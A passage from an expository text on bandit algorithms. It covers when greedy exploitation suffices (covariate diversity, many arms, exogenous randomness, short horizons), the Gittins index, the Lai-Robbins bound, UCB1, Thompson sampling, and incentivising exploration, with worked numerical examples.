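On the news site, a result for one article also gives information about the other because both share the same weights. If age and blood pressure affect the response to two drugs differently, a doctor can't use results for one drug to learn the weights for the other. She has to keep using both drugs, on varied patients.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, found a condition on the patients that guarantees this. They call it *covariate diversity*, and it requires a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u,

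λ_min( E[ X Xᵀ · 1{X·u ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀

Here X is a random patient's list of features, and the indicator 1{X·u ≥ 0} keeps only the patients on one side of a line through the origin. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures how much information those patients give about the combination of features they reveal least about. The condition therefore means that, for any such line, the patients on each side vary enough to determine every weight.

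A greedy doctor choosing between two drugs draws this kind of line, because she gives drug 1 whenever the patient's features times the difference in estimated weights is positive. If each patient has two features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, there are four equally common types of patient. Any line through the origin leaves at least two types on each side that are not mirror images of each other, and λ₀ is 0.5. Even if the doctor's estimates are badly wrong, half the patients get each drug, so she can detect the errors from the results.

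Under this condition the greedy learner's regret grows only as log T, the best rate any algorithm can reach in this setting. The proof also assumes that few patients are close to the borderline between the drugs. If many are, the guarantee weakens, at worst to regret that grows as √T.

The theorem has two restrictions that matter a great deal in practice. It covers only two arms. With three, an arm can look second best for every patient, and the greedy learner then never uses it. The payoffs also can't include a constant term, such as a fixed benefit that drug 1 gives to every patient. Allowing for one would require a feature that equals 1 for everybody, and dividing patients by that feature puts them all on the same side. The doctor could then believe that drug 1 is better for everyone and never prescribe drug 2 again. Since one option is often better for nearly everyone, the second restriction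 excludes many real problems.

Without these restrictions, Bastani and colleagues prove only that the greedy learner succeeds with some probability, which rises with more initial data and falls with noisier results and more arms. Kannan and colleagues show that if each arm has its own weights, random shifts are enough only after a *warm start*, a stock of initial results for every arm. The size of the warm start does not depend on T, but it grows as the shifts get smaller. Without it, regret is linear with constant probability in some simple problems.

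### Checking whether customers differ enough

A practitioner can test for variety while the learner runs, as Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm does. For each arm, it adds up X Xᵀ over everyone who has received that arm, and after t rounds it compares the smallest eigenvalue of the total with λ₀t/4. If the eigenvalue for any arm is below that threshold, Greedy-First switches to an algorithm that explores.

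If the doctor expects the four types of patient above in equal numbers, the line after 1,000 patients is 0.5 × 1,000/4 = 125. Suppose 500 patients got drug 1, half of type (1, 1) and half of type (1, −1). Its smallest eigenvalue is 500, well above the line, so it passes. Suppose the other 500 got drug 2 and were all of type (−1, −1), because no patients of type (−1, 1) came. Their outcomes determine the sum of the drug's two weights but not either weight separately, so its smallest eigenvalue is 0 and it fails the test. Since λ₀ is usually unknown, Bastani and colleagues suggest estimating it from an initial greedy run with many more rounds than the number of arms times the number of features.

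Greedy-First has logarithmic regret with any number of arms, even without covariate diversity. It explores only once the collected data indicate a need to. The check that triggers exploration also identifies the arm that lacks varied data, so a doctor can decide whether to test that drug further or stop using it.

### Variation that does not help

Variation among visitors doesn't help if it leaves out a feature whose weight the site has wrong. Suppose the news site also offers a video, with features (0, 1) for every visitor, while its articles have features (x, 0), where x varies between −1 and 1 across visitors. The true weights are 0.5 and 1, so the video's expected reward is 1 and an article's is never more than 0.5. After an unlucky trial of the video, the site has the first weight right but estimates the second as −1. It now expects −1 from the video and at least −0.5 from any article,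 so it shows only articles. Its predictions for articles are right for every visitor, and because their second feature is always 0, it never corrects the second weight.

Slivkins and colleagues prove a general version of this failure in their work on decoys. They also prove that a problem with shared linear weights has no decoy if the possible features of every arm cover all directions, independently of the other arms.

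Exploiting alone works here because of the linear formula as much as the variety of visitors. If the site assumes only that similar visitors like similar articles, almost every problem has a decoy of the kind that trapped the café, however varied the visitors are. Practitioners should therefore check whether the formula holds as well as whether visitors vary enough, for example by fitting the formula to some groups of visitors and predicting the results for others.

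### Many good arms

A large variety of arms can also protect a greedy learner. One unlucky result can rule out the only good arm when there are two, but among hundreds, a few good arms will almost certainly avoid bad luck. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems in which the number of arms k is at least √T. It assumes that each arm's average payoff is drawn at random from a distribution between 0 and 1, and that the share of arms within a small distance ε of 1 is proportional to ε. A uniform distribution satisfies this.

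For example, when payoffs are 0 or 1, an arm that truly pays 0.95 on average has a 75% chance that its running average never falls to 0.8 or lower. Averaged over all arms, good and bad, the chance is 10%. If at least one arm's average stays above 0.8, the greedy learner always has an option with an average above 0.8, so it can't settle on an arm that truly pays less than 0.8. With k arms, the chance that none stays above 0.8 is 0.9ᵏ, which is 81% for two arms, 35% for ten and about 0.5% for fifty.

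More arms justify a higher bar. With k arms, the learner can expect to end up within roughly 1/k of the best possible payoff, up to a constant, which costs about T/k in total. Trying every arm costs about k. The regret is therefore of the order of

max(k, T/k)

up to logarithmic factors, and it is smallest when k is about √T. For 10,000 rounds that means 100 arms. If there are more, the learner should pick 100 at random and ignore the rest. Bayati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than √T here, so for payoffs of 0 or 1 the greedy learner is about as good as possible. For noisier payoffs, such as amounts of money, their guarantee is weaker: about T^(2/3) if the learner tries about T^(2/3) arms.

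The results do not contradict the decoy theorem, because the number of arms grows with the number of rounds. If k stays at 100 while T increases, T/k is linear in T, and the learner keeps losing about a hundredth of a unit per round.

Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, dropped the assumption that nature draws the arms at random. For any set of K arms with average payoffs between 0 and 1, and for every ε > 0, the greedy learner's regret is at most

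T·exp(−N_ε·ε²/2) + 3εT + 6K/ε + (the sum of all the arms' gaps to the best arm)

where N_ε is the number of arms within ε of the best. The first term covers the case in which all the near-best arms have bad luck. If average payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random sample of about T^(3/5) arms brings the regret down to about T^(4/5), ignoring logarithms.

The constants are large. With 10,000 rounds and ε = 0.1, the first term becomes small only when there are about 1,000 near-best arms, but the third term already exceeds 10,000 when K is 167. The formula then guarantees nothing, because a learner can't lose more than 1 per round. Jedor and colleagues' comparison for settings on a continuous scale has the same problem. Their bound for the greedy learner is lower than that of a leading exploring algorithm up to about 12,000 rounds, but at that point both bounds exceed 12,000. Simulations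 by Bayati and colleagues give better evidence for greedy learners at realistic numbers of rounds. In these simulations, a greedy learner restricted to a random sample of arms beat every rival they tried.

The arms and rounds are easy to count, but it is harder to find out whether near-best arms are common. Records of similar past options help. For example, a bookshop can look at how sales were spread across last year's titles. If one title in a thousand sells far more than all the others, a random sample of 100 titles will miss it nine times in ten.

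### Randomness that actions do not affect

Suppose a grocer has 4 crates of milk, orders 3 more, and sells 5 during the day, leaving her with 2. With no order she would have been one crate short, and with an order of 6 she would have had 5 left over. She can work out the result of every order she might have placed from that one day's demand, just as an investor who buys one stock can see from the evening's share prices how the others would have done.

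*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* extends this to decisions that affect later ones, as when today's leftover milk becomes part of tomorrow's stock. In such a problem, which the paper terms an *exogenous* decision process, the state has one part that the learner controls, such as stock, and one that develops on its own, such as demand. The learner knows how stock, order and demand determine the next day's stock, and the payoff for every combination. The only unknown is how demand behaves.

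The learner in the main theorem counts how often each level of demand has followed each other level and treats those frequencies as the true probabilities. It then works out the best plan for, say, a week, by calculating backwards from the last day. It follows the plan, adds the new demand figures and repeats. With H steps in each episode, K episodes and |Ξ| possible levels of demand, its regret is with high probability at most of the order of

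H² · |Ξ| · √K

up to logarithmic factors. The number of possible stock levels and orders does not appear, because the grocer learns about demand equally fast whatever she orders. The main difficulty in the proof is that nobody sees where the best plan would have led. The solution is to imagine that plan facing the same sequence of demand as the learner did.

Like the bounds for many arms, this one is loose. For a seven-day week and ten levels of demand it comes to 490·√K, while the payoff for a week is at most 7. The bound therefore exceeds the largest possible loss until K passes 4,900 weeks, or about 94 years. A second theorem covers continuous stock levels if a linear formula describes the future value of stock. If the formula is slightly wrong, the bound gains a term that grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

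The paper also proves that its assumptions matter. For every learner that only exploits, there is a problem with unknown payoffs, and another with an unknown rule for the next state, on which the learner's regret grows linearly. The result for unknown payoffs is unsurprising, since a one-step problem of that kind is an ordinary bandit. A greedy learner may still do well on some of these problems, but the result limits the paper's claim to have overturned the view that learners need exploration. The theorems that support exploiting alone apply where every choice reveals what the others would have brought, so exploration adds nothing.

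A practitioner should check three things:

- *The learner's actions do not change the random part.* A household battery can buy and sell electricity without moving the market price, but a very large trader's orders may move it. Comparing what follows large and small orders in similar conditions gives a first test.
- *The records show the random part in full.* A shop that records only sales learns from a sold-out day that demand was at least 7, but not whether it was 7 or 70.
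- *The rules are right.* Applying them to old records should reproduce the stock levels and payoffs that actually followed.

### Short horizons

In all these cases the greedy learner gathers enough information. It can also do well without it if the problem ends before its mistakes add up. In *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) split the greedy learner's regret into a one-off loss from trying arms that it later drops and a loss from settling on a wrong arm, which grows with every round. An exploring learner accepts more of the first loss to avoid the second.

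However, the algorithm that performs well in their tests isn't the plain greedy learner. It picks the arm with the highest value of

(successes + α) / (tries + β)

where α and β are made-up successes and tries. Suppose α is 2 and β is 0. An arm that failed on its only try scores 2/1 = 2, while an arm with 6 successes in 10 tries scores 0.8. The learner goes back to the unlucky arm and drops it only after two more failures, when its score is 2/3. The extra successes favour arms with few tries, as optimism does, so this is really a mild exploring learner with a greedy formula.

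Zhou and colleagues also calculate when α should be zero, which leaves the plain greedy learner. With two arms that pay 0 or 1, their result simplifies to a horizon of

T₀ = p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₁ − p₂)²

rounds, where p₁ and p₂ are the true payoffs. Up to T₀, made-up successes do not improve their estimate of regret. For payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5, T₀ is only 24 rounds. For a web page that converts 5% of visitors against one that converts 4%, it is 475 visitors. Beyond T₀, the best α grows with the logarithm of the horizon. For payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5 over 10,000 rounds it is about 7, and the estimated regret is about 8. The plain greedy learner, after one try of each arm, loses at least 290.

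A practitioner does not know p₁ and p₂ but can put a plausible payoff and the smallest difference worth finding into the formula. The result is a rough guide, because Zhou and colleagues derived the formula for large α and the plain greedy learner has α = 0.

Their simulations show how quickly the plain greedy learner falls behind. They drew each arm's payoff uniformly between 0.01 and 0.99 and averaged the regret over 100 sets of arms, with 5,000 runs each. The table compares the plain greedy learner with their version, which sets α and β from the data, and with two standard learners that explore. UCB1 ranks arms by optimistic estimates of their payoffs, and Thompson sampling picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far.

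| Learner | 2 arms, 1,200 rounds | 2 arms, 3,200 rounds | 5 arms, 3,000 rounds | 5 arms, 8,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy | 42.5 | 112 | 132 | 347 |
| Greedy with made-up successes | 4.16 | 5.54 | 18.0 | 25.0 |
| UCB1 | 21.4 | 32.6 | 114 | 168 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.04 | 7.92 | 24.1 | 30.1 |

With two arms, the plain greedy learner loses 0.035 per round at both lengths, so its regret already grows linearly. With five arms and 3,000 rounds, it does not do much worse than UCB1, which explores heavily, but it loses more than five times as much as Thompson sampling. As the horizon shortens, light exploration becomes better than heavy exploration long before no exploration becomes the best choice.

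### Reasons to avoid exploring

There is reason to avoid even light exploration, which loses little overall, when each round is a decision about a person, as in the lending, parole and drug trials that Kannan and colleagues point to. Exploring then means giving a patient a treatment that the doctor believes is worse, or releasing a prisoner whom the court believes to be dangerous, to improve later decisions. The person who bears the burden usually doesn't benefit. Raghavan and colleagues note that exploration in medicine may even be illegal. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018), an earlier version of their work, treats this burden on individuals as the main reason to study the greedy learner.

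There are also commercial reasons not to explore. Bastani and colleagues give the example of an unsuitable advertisement that drives a customer away for good. Raghavan and colleagues add that systems that explore are harder to build and need managers' support.

A greedy learner can still do harm. If each arm has its own weights, Kannan and colleagues' guarantee requires a warm start, meaning that some people must receive each option first. A greedy learner that gets stuck also harms everyone who comes later. Kannan and colleagues cite predictive policing, in which a program sends officers to areas where it expects crime and then learns only about crimes there. Researchers have blamed this lack of exploration for unfair treatment of the districts that the program keeps choosing.

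## What deliberate exploration costs and when it pays

Exploring is not always worthwhile, even where a greedy learner can get stuck, because the learner needs enough remaining rounds to use what it finds out.

### A sure payoff against an untried arm

Suppose a safe arm pays 0.6 in every round. A second arm pays 1 or 0, nobody has tried it, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After s successes and f failures, the learner's estimate of that rate is

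(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

which is 1/2 before the first try, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure. The greedy learner compares 0.5 with 0.6 and never touches the second arm. In four cases out of ten this is a mistake, because the true rate is above 0.6.

Whether one try is worthwhile depends on how many rounds are left. The way to find out is backward induction, which means settling the last round first and working back to the present. With three rounds left, it goes like this:

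- *Third round.* After two successes the estimate is 0.75, so the learner plays the new arm. After one success and one failure it is 0.5, so the learner takes the safe 0.6.
- *Second round, after a success.* Playing the new arm again brings 0.667 now. Two times in three it succeeds and leads to 0.75, and otherwise the learner falls back on 0.6. The total is 0.667 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.367, which beats the 1.2 from two safe rounds.
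- *Second round, after a failure.* Another try is worth only 0.333 + 0.6 = 0.933, so the learner plays safe for 1.2.
- *First round.* Trying the new arm is worth 0.5 + ½ × 1.367 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.783. Three safe rounds are worth 1.8.

The first try gives up 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 in immediate payoff. Half the time it succeeds and raises the value of the remaining rounds by 0.167, so the expected gain from the information is 0.083, slightly too little to make up for the loss.

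With four rounds left, a success on the first try leaves three rounds in which to use the result. After two successes, the expected reward from the last two rounds is 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.5. After one success, the expected reward from the last three rounds is therefore 0.667 + ⅔ × 1.5 + ⅓ × 1.2 = 2.067, compared with 1.8 for playing safe. This gain of 0.267 comes only if the first try succeeds, which has probability ½, so the information now adds 0.133 on average, while trying still gives up 0.1 in the first round. Over all four rounds, the expected reward is 2.433 for trying first and 2.4 for playing safe.

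| Rounds left | Stay safe | Try the new arm first | Safe payoff at which the two would be equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 | 0.616 |
| 5 | 3.000 | 3.087 | 0.636 |

The advantage keeps growing with more rounds, but it is limited. A learner that knew the new arm's true rate would average 0.68 a round, so over 1,000 rounds exploration can add at most 80 to the safe arm's 600.

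### The Gittins index

With several untried arms, backward induction has to follow every combination of results on all of them, which soon becomes infeasible. John Gittins solved a version of the bandit problem in the 1970s, although the statistician Peter Whittle recalled a colleague saying that it was not the kind of problem that could be solved (Scully and Terenin, 2025, *The Gittins Index*).

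In that version the rounds go on indefinitely, but later payoffs count for less. The learner multiplies a payoff that is t rounds away by γᵗ, where γ (gamma) is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.9, the next round's payoff counts for 90% of its value and the one after for 81%. The weights of all rounds, including the current one, add up to 10, the same total as ten undiscounted rounds.

The Gittins index of an arm is the guaranteed payoff per round that would leave the learner indifferent between taking it forever and playing the arm at least once more, with the right to switch to the guaranteed payoff at any later time. The last column of the table above gives the same kind of break-even figure for a fixed number of rounds. By Gittins's theorem, always playing the arm with the highest index maximizes the learner's expected discounted payoff. Each index depends only on that arm's own record,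 so the computation grows in proportion to the number of arms, whereas Tehrani and colleagues note that the effort of solving the whole problem directly grows exponentially.

The index of the untried arm above is about 0.70 if γ is 0.9 and about 0.87 if γ is 0.99. An arm with an expected reward of 0.5 can therefore be a better choice than a certain reward of 0.8 if the learner values future rewards enough.

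Comparing options with a sure payoff can lead to better choices than more obvious ways of valuing information. In an example from Scully and Terenin, a player may keep the contents of one box. One box is already open and holds 10. Closed box A holds 14 or nothing with equal chances, closed box B holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing, and looking inside either costs 1. A player who thinks one step ahead expects A to improve on 10 by ½ × 4 − 1 = 1, and B by only ⅕ × 8 − 1 = 0.6. She therefore opens A first, and then B if A is empty. This earns her 11.3 on average, compared with 11.4 for the opposite order.

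The index gives the right order for opening the boxes. A closed box's index is the sum in hand at which paying to open it would just break even. This is 12 for the first box, since ½ × (14 − 12) = 1, and 13 for the second, since ⅕ × (18 − 13) = 1. The player should open the second box first because the first is still available if the second fails, whereas a player who starts with the first box and finds 14 has no reason to open the second.

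The theorem requires independent arms that change only when played, and a learner with a prior probability for every possible success rate. It does not cover the shop owner, who learns about other prices from her sales at one, or a plain bandit with several unknown arms and a fixed last round. Scully and Terenin call the exact result fragile, but argue that a rule built on the same comparison often does well where it is no longer optimal, such as in searching for good settings for an expensive experiment.

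### Stopping while wrong

A learner that plans optimally can still settle permanently on the wrong arm. Michael Rothschild showed this in 1974 for a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices, starts with a prior probability for the demand at each, and maximizes discounted income over an unlimited future. According to Harrison and colleagues, Rothschild found that such a seller is not, in general, certain to learn the true demand. The seller tries the other prices a finite number of times and then settles on one, which may not be the best.

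The safe arm shows why this can be rational. Take γ = 0.9, so that later rounds together have nine times the weight of the current one. Trying the new arm once gives up 0.1 in expected reward now. The try succeeds with probability 0.5, and simply staying with the new arm after a success gains an expected 0.067 a round. The expected later gain is therefore 0.5 × 0.067 × 9 ≈ 0.3, which is more than the 0.1 given up, so the learner should try the new arm once.

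Now suppose the first try fails. The learner's estimate falls to 1/3, so a second try would sacrifice 0.6 − 0.333 = 0.267 in expected payoff. The new arm still has a 16% chance of being better. But even if the second try revealed the arm's exact success rate, knowing it would add an average of only 0.021 a round, or 0.19 in all. The learner therefore returns to the safe arm and stays there, since it learns nothing about the new arm from the safe arm's payoffs. In 8% of all cases, the learner abandons a better arm for good. If that arm's true rate is 0.9, the learner loses a third of the attainable payoff in every later round.

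McLennan extended the result in 1984 to a seller who can charge any price in a range and knows that demand follows one of two lines. A greedy seller facing this problem can get stuck at the price where the lines cross, and McLennan showed that for some pairs of lines an optimal seller's prices may converge to the same point. Harrison and colleagues stress that discounting is crucial to this result. It limits the total value of future customers, so at some point another experiment costs more than it can earn. If customers counted equally and kept coming, even a small loss on each one would eventually add up to more than the cost of another experiment.

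Linear regret therefore doesn't prove bad judgment. The regret formula gives the millionth customer the same weight as the first, but a seller who may be out of business in five years has good reason to give later customers less weight. Tehrani and colleagues object to the optimal policy because it is best on average over all the markets the seller thought possible, while a seller faces only one of them and may prefer a policy that is certain to find the right price there. A Bayesian would answer that the seller doesn't know which market she faces, so she has to rely on the average. That answer is sound only if her prior is sound, and few sellers could defend their priors in detail.

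### The least that learning can cost

If all rounds count equally, there is a limit to how cheaply anyone can learn. In 1985 Lai and Robbins, who had earlier shown that a greedy controller can get stuck, proved that for unrelated arms, as T grows, the ratio R(T)/ln T cannot settle below

the sum over all worse arms a of (μ\* − μ(a)) / KL(μ(a), μ\*)

where, for payoffs of 0 or 1,

KL(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

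The quantity KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly results from an arm with success rate p rule out the rate q. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 it is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204

so the bound is 0.1/0.0204 × ln T, or about 4.9 × ln T.

The logarithm comes from the size of the possible mistake. Permanently dropping the better arm can lose up to 0.1 × T in expected reward, so the learner must keep the probability of that mistake to about 1/T. The chance that n results from a 0.5 arm look like results from a 0.6 arm shrinks roughly as e^(−0.0204·n). Reducing it to 1/T takes ln T/0.0204, or about 49 × ln T, tries of the worse arm, and each try gives up 0.1 in expected reward. With ten times as many rounds, the learner needs about 113 more tries and loses about 11 more in expected reward.

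The greedy learner in the opening example, which tried each arm once, loses at least 0.02 × T.

| Rounds | Lai–Robbins, 4.9 × ln T | Greedy learner, at least 0.02 × T |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 68 | 20,000 |

The Lai–Robbins figure is asymptotic. It describes how regret grows over very many rounds and is not guaranteed to hold at any particular number. In the first row it is false as a minimum, because no learner can lose more than 10 in 100 rounds. Both columns are also lower bounds, so the point where they cross, at about 1,800 rounds, is not the point at which exploring starts to do better than the greedy learner. But some learners have regret that grows with the logarithm of T, including one that Lai and Robbins constructed for certain payoff distributions, so beyond some number of rounds the greedy learner must have higher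 regret.

The bound applies only to learners whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem. It does not cover a learner that always plays the first arm, which has no regret when that arm is best. Nor does it contradict the regret of about 8 over 10,000 rounds that Zhou and colleagues estimate on these success rates with made-up successes, because they chose the number of made-up successes knowing both rates.

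### Random exploration at a fixed rate

The simplest exploration method has one parameter, the exploration rate ε (epsilon). In each round, the learner plays the arm with the highest average reward so far with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks any arm at random. It then updates the average of the arm it played.

Suppose ε = 0.05, the two arms have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and the better arm fails on its only try. Random picks return the learner to that arm about once in 40 rounds. If the worse arm's average has settled near 0.5, the better arm needs one more success than failures to overtake it. Starting from one failure, this takes ten more tries on average. The learner therefore switches to the better arm after about 400 rounds, having lost about 40 successes.

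Afterwards, the learner keeps making random picks, and half of them land on the worse arm. These picks lose an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0025 per round, or 25 over 10,000 rounds and 2,500 over a million. The learner's regret therefore grows linearly, as the greedy learner's does, but at most an eighth as fast.

The obvious repair is to explore less as evidence accumulates. Rao (2020), in *Multi-Armed Bandits*, a set of lecture slides, gives a schedule for K arms that makes regret logarithmic:

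ε in round t = min(1, c·K / (d²·t))

where c is a constant and d is the gap between the best arm and the next. With c = 1 and d = 0.1, the learner picks at random for the first 200 rounds, in one round out of five by round 1,000, and in one out of fifty by round 10,000. Over a million rounds its random picks cost about 95. But d is exactly what the learner does not know, as Rao points out. If the true gap is 0.02, the schedule calls for 25 times as much exploration. Rao's practical advice is that some schedule of decay helps considerably even so.

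### Upper confidence bounds

Random exploration wastes tries, since it returns to an arm that has failed 5,000 times as readily as to one that has failed once. UCB1, the standard optimistic method, spends its tries where the uncertainty is. It plays every arm once. From then on, in round t, it gives each arm the score

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times it has played that arm, and plays the arm with the highest score. If an arm owes its high score to few tries, playing it soon lowers the score.

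After the same unlucky start, UCB1 tries the better arm again by round seven at the latest. In the most misleading case, the worse arm keeps succeeding every time. In round six its score is then 1 + 0.95 = 1.95, and the better arm's is 0 + 1.89 = 1.89. In round seven the scores are 1.88 and 1.97, so UCB1 picks the better arm.

The ln t in the formula is essential, because intervals with a fixed η leave a lasting chance of failure. When everyone ranks arms by the top of the interval, the bound that Banihashem and colleagues prove for regret over T rounds is, constants aside, about

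T · e^(−η) + η

The first term is the loss from cases in which the better arm falls short even at the top of its interval, and the second is the loss from the extra tries that a wide interval causes. With T = 10,000 and η = 2, the sum is about 1,355, nearly all of it from the first term. The best η is ln T, so it grows with T. Here it is 9.2, which reduces the sum to about 10. Wider intervals than that add more loss from extra tries than they remove from the first term.

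UCB1 is not given T, so it widens its intervals as it goes. The score of an arm it has stopped playing rises with ln t until the arm gets another try, and these tries become rarer but never stop. If each arm's observed average equals its true mean, UCB1 plays the 0.5 arm about 880 times in the first 10,000 rounds, for a regret of about 88, and about 2,500 times in a million. In the long run it needs about 200 × ln T tries of the worse arm, four times the Lai–Robbins minimum.

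### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, the oldest of these methods, often loses less reward while exploring. Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* traces bandit problems to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson. He was troubled by the cruelty of medical trials that keep assigning treatments without regard to the results, even when one is visibly doing better.

The learner keeps a probability distribution for each arm's success rate, and might start by treating every rate as equally likely. In each round it draws one random value from each distribution, plays the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the result.

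After the unlucky start, the better arm has one failure and the worse arm one success. The chance that the better arm's draw is higher is 1/6, so the learner may try that arm again right away. Suppose the worse arm then succeeds in 50 of 100 tries. Its draws now lie close to 0.5, while the better arm's distribution is still wide, and its draw exceeds 0.5 one time in four. The learner returns to the neglected arm more often as the other arm's results prove mediocre.

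Thompson sampling also explores less over time without a preset schedule. If one arm has 60 successes in 100 tries and the other has 50 in 100, the second still gets about 8% of the rounds, and further results in line with the true rates lower that share. The method does not require the gap or the horizon in advance, and Banihashem and colleagues group it with UCB1 among the methods that attain the logarithmic rate. But it does require a starting distribution, and a learner that starts out nearly certain that an arm is bad will be slow to discover otherwise.

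### Choosing an informative experiment

None of these three methods takes into account which experiment would reveal the most. When arms share a structure, a learner can do better by considering this. Tehrani and colleagues add an *exploration price* to their seller's rule. The seller occasionally charges the price at which the two most likely demand curves differ most in their predictions. This speeds up learning and lowers regret, but the seller has to know more of each curve.

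A well-chosen experiment can cost the seller with the two demand lines very little. While stuck at a price of 1, the seller loses 0.044 per customer if the steep line is true and 0.033 if the flat one is. At the lowest allowed price, 0.5, the chance of a sale is 95% under the steep line and 65% under the flat line, so a refusal is seven times as likely under the flat line. Starting from the belief that keeps the price at 1, the seller needs roughly ten to twenty customers at 0.5 to become 99% sure which line is true. The experiment costs less than 2 in lost income, which the seller earns back within about sixty customers at the better price.

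### Who pays

The seller who experiments on ten or twenty customers bears the losses and gets the benefit, while a patient in an experiment usually bears only the losses. If a hospital treats 10,000 patients with two drugs that cure 60% and 50% of patients, UCB1 gives the worse drug to about 880 of them, and about 88 fewer people recover than if everyone had received the better one. Nearly all the patients who benefit from those 880 results are treated later.

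Adapting to the evidence can shrink this group, which was Thompson's aim. A conventional trial of 300 patients per drug loses 30 recoveries and picks the wrong drug about seven times in a thousand, so it works very well at this gap. But its designers have to fix the length before they know the gap. If the drugs cure 80% and 50%, most of the 300 patients given the worse drug receive it after the evidence has shown which drug is better. If the cure rates are 52% and 50%, the trial picks the worse drug about three times in ten.

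In medicine, a doctor or a trial protocol decides who gets which treatment. Elsewhere people choose for themselves, and they have little reason to pick an option that looks worse so that others can learn from it. Economists call information a public good because everyone can use it once somebody has produced it. When several long-lived people face the same bandit and watch one another's results, each is tempted to wait for the others to experiment, so together they experiment too little.

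### Persuading people to explore

Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, asked what a planner can do when people arrive one at a time, choose once, and care only about their own payoffs. The planner sees all past results and decides what to reveal to people, but cannot pay them.

In their example there are two actions, each with a fixed but unknown payoff, so one try reveals it. The first action's payoff is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, with an average of 2. The second's lies between −5 and 5, with an average of 0. The first person takes the first action because its average is higher. If the planner publishes the result, the second person tries the other action only if the first action's payoff was below 0, which happens one time in six. In the other five cases nobody ever tries the second action, even though its payoff could be as high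 as 5.

Kremer and colleagues' planner keeps the result secret and gives each person only a recommendation. The planner recommends the untried action to the second person whenever the first action's payoff was less than 1. The second person knows this rule, so on hearing the recommendation they infer that the first action's payoff is between −1 and 1, with an average of 0. That is no better than the untried action's average, so they have no reason to refuse.

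The third person hears "take the second action" in two situations. Either the second person has tried it and it proved better, or the first action's payoff was between 1 and a threshold set by the planner, and the third person is to be the first to try the second action. They can't tell which. The expected gain in the first case offsets the expected loss in the second, as long as the threshold is not too high. The condition Kremer and colleagues derive gives a threshold of about 2.46. They print a figure equivalent to 3.23, but at that threshold the third person would do better to ignore the recommendation. The thresholds for the fourth and fifth people are about 3.57 and 4.45, and the sixth person tries the second action if the first action's payoff was higher still.

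| Place in line | Average payoff if everyone sees past results | Average payoff with recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2nd | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| 3rd to 5th | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 6th | 2.25 | 2.17 |
| 7th onwards | 2.25 | 2.60 |

From the seventh person on, everyone takes the better of the two actions. Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of people who explore never exceeds a fixed limit, however long the line, so the average loss per person in a line of T people shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The second to sixth people together lose about 0.93 compared with full disclosure, but the next three together gain more than that.

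None of the early arrivals does worse on average than by taking the first action blindly, which is what they would do without a planner. But the third, fourth and fifth would each have earned 0.25 more if the planner had shared its information with them. The navigation company Waze faces the same problem. Its president admitted that it sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road, and Kremer and colleagues note that Waze has to be careful how often it sacrifices drivers in this way.

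They also give a case in which disclosure kept new data from being collected. An Israeli court ordered the government to publish how children fared after liver transplants in public hospitals. The numbers were far too small to be statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly took their children abroad, and the operations in Israel almost stopped.

The method works only if people understand the planner's rule, trust the planner to follow it, and have no other way of seeing the results. These conditions are hard to meet where customers read one another's reviews. There must also be some chance that the first action's payoff is lower than the second's expected payoff. If the first action's payoff could never fall below 0, no recommendation would persuade anyone to try the second, because everyone would know that the first was at least as good a bet.

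The conflict disappears if people don't know their place in line, because each then expects the average outcome, which exploration improves. Drivers know at least whether they are traveling before, during or after rush hour, so in an extension of the model people know their block of the line but not their exact place. Larger blocks bring the planner closer to what it could achieve by giving orders, but they also give people a reason to find out their exact place.

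A planner with money can also let everyone see the full history and pay people to try what looks worse, as in some of the later research that Banihashem and colleagues survey. Kremer and colleagues argue that in their model the planner should spend the whole budget on the second person. In the example, a payment of 2 would make the second person willing to try the untried action, whatever the first action had paid. Everyone from the third person on would then get 2.60, and the third to sixth alone would gain 2.23 between them, slightly more than the payment.

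## Limits on what can be learned from a fixed dataset

Paying or persuading people to explore gives a learner new results, but a batch learner chooses once, using only the records it already has. In every later round, it loses on average the difference between the best average payoff and the average payoff of what it chose. How small it can make that difference depends mostly on what the records contain.

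### Coverage

Researchers measure coverage with the *coverage coefficient*. For each combination of situation and action, they divide its share of decisions under the best policy by its share in the data. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. Suppose the best treatment policy would give a certain drug to feverish patients in 10% of all its decisions, while the hospital's records show that combination in 0.5% of decisions. The ratio for that combination is 20. The coefficient is 1 if every combination is as common in the records as under the best policy, and infinite if the records never contain something that the policy would do.

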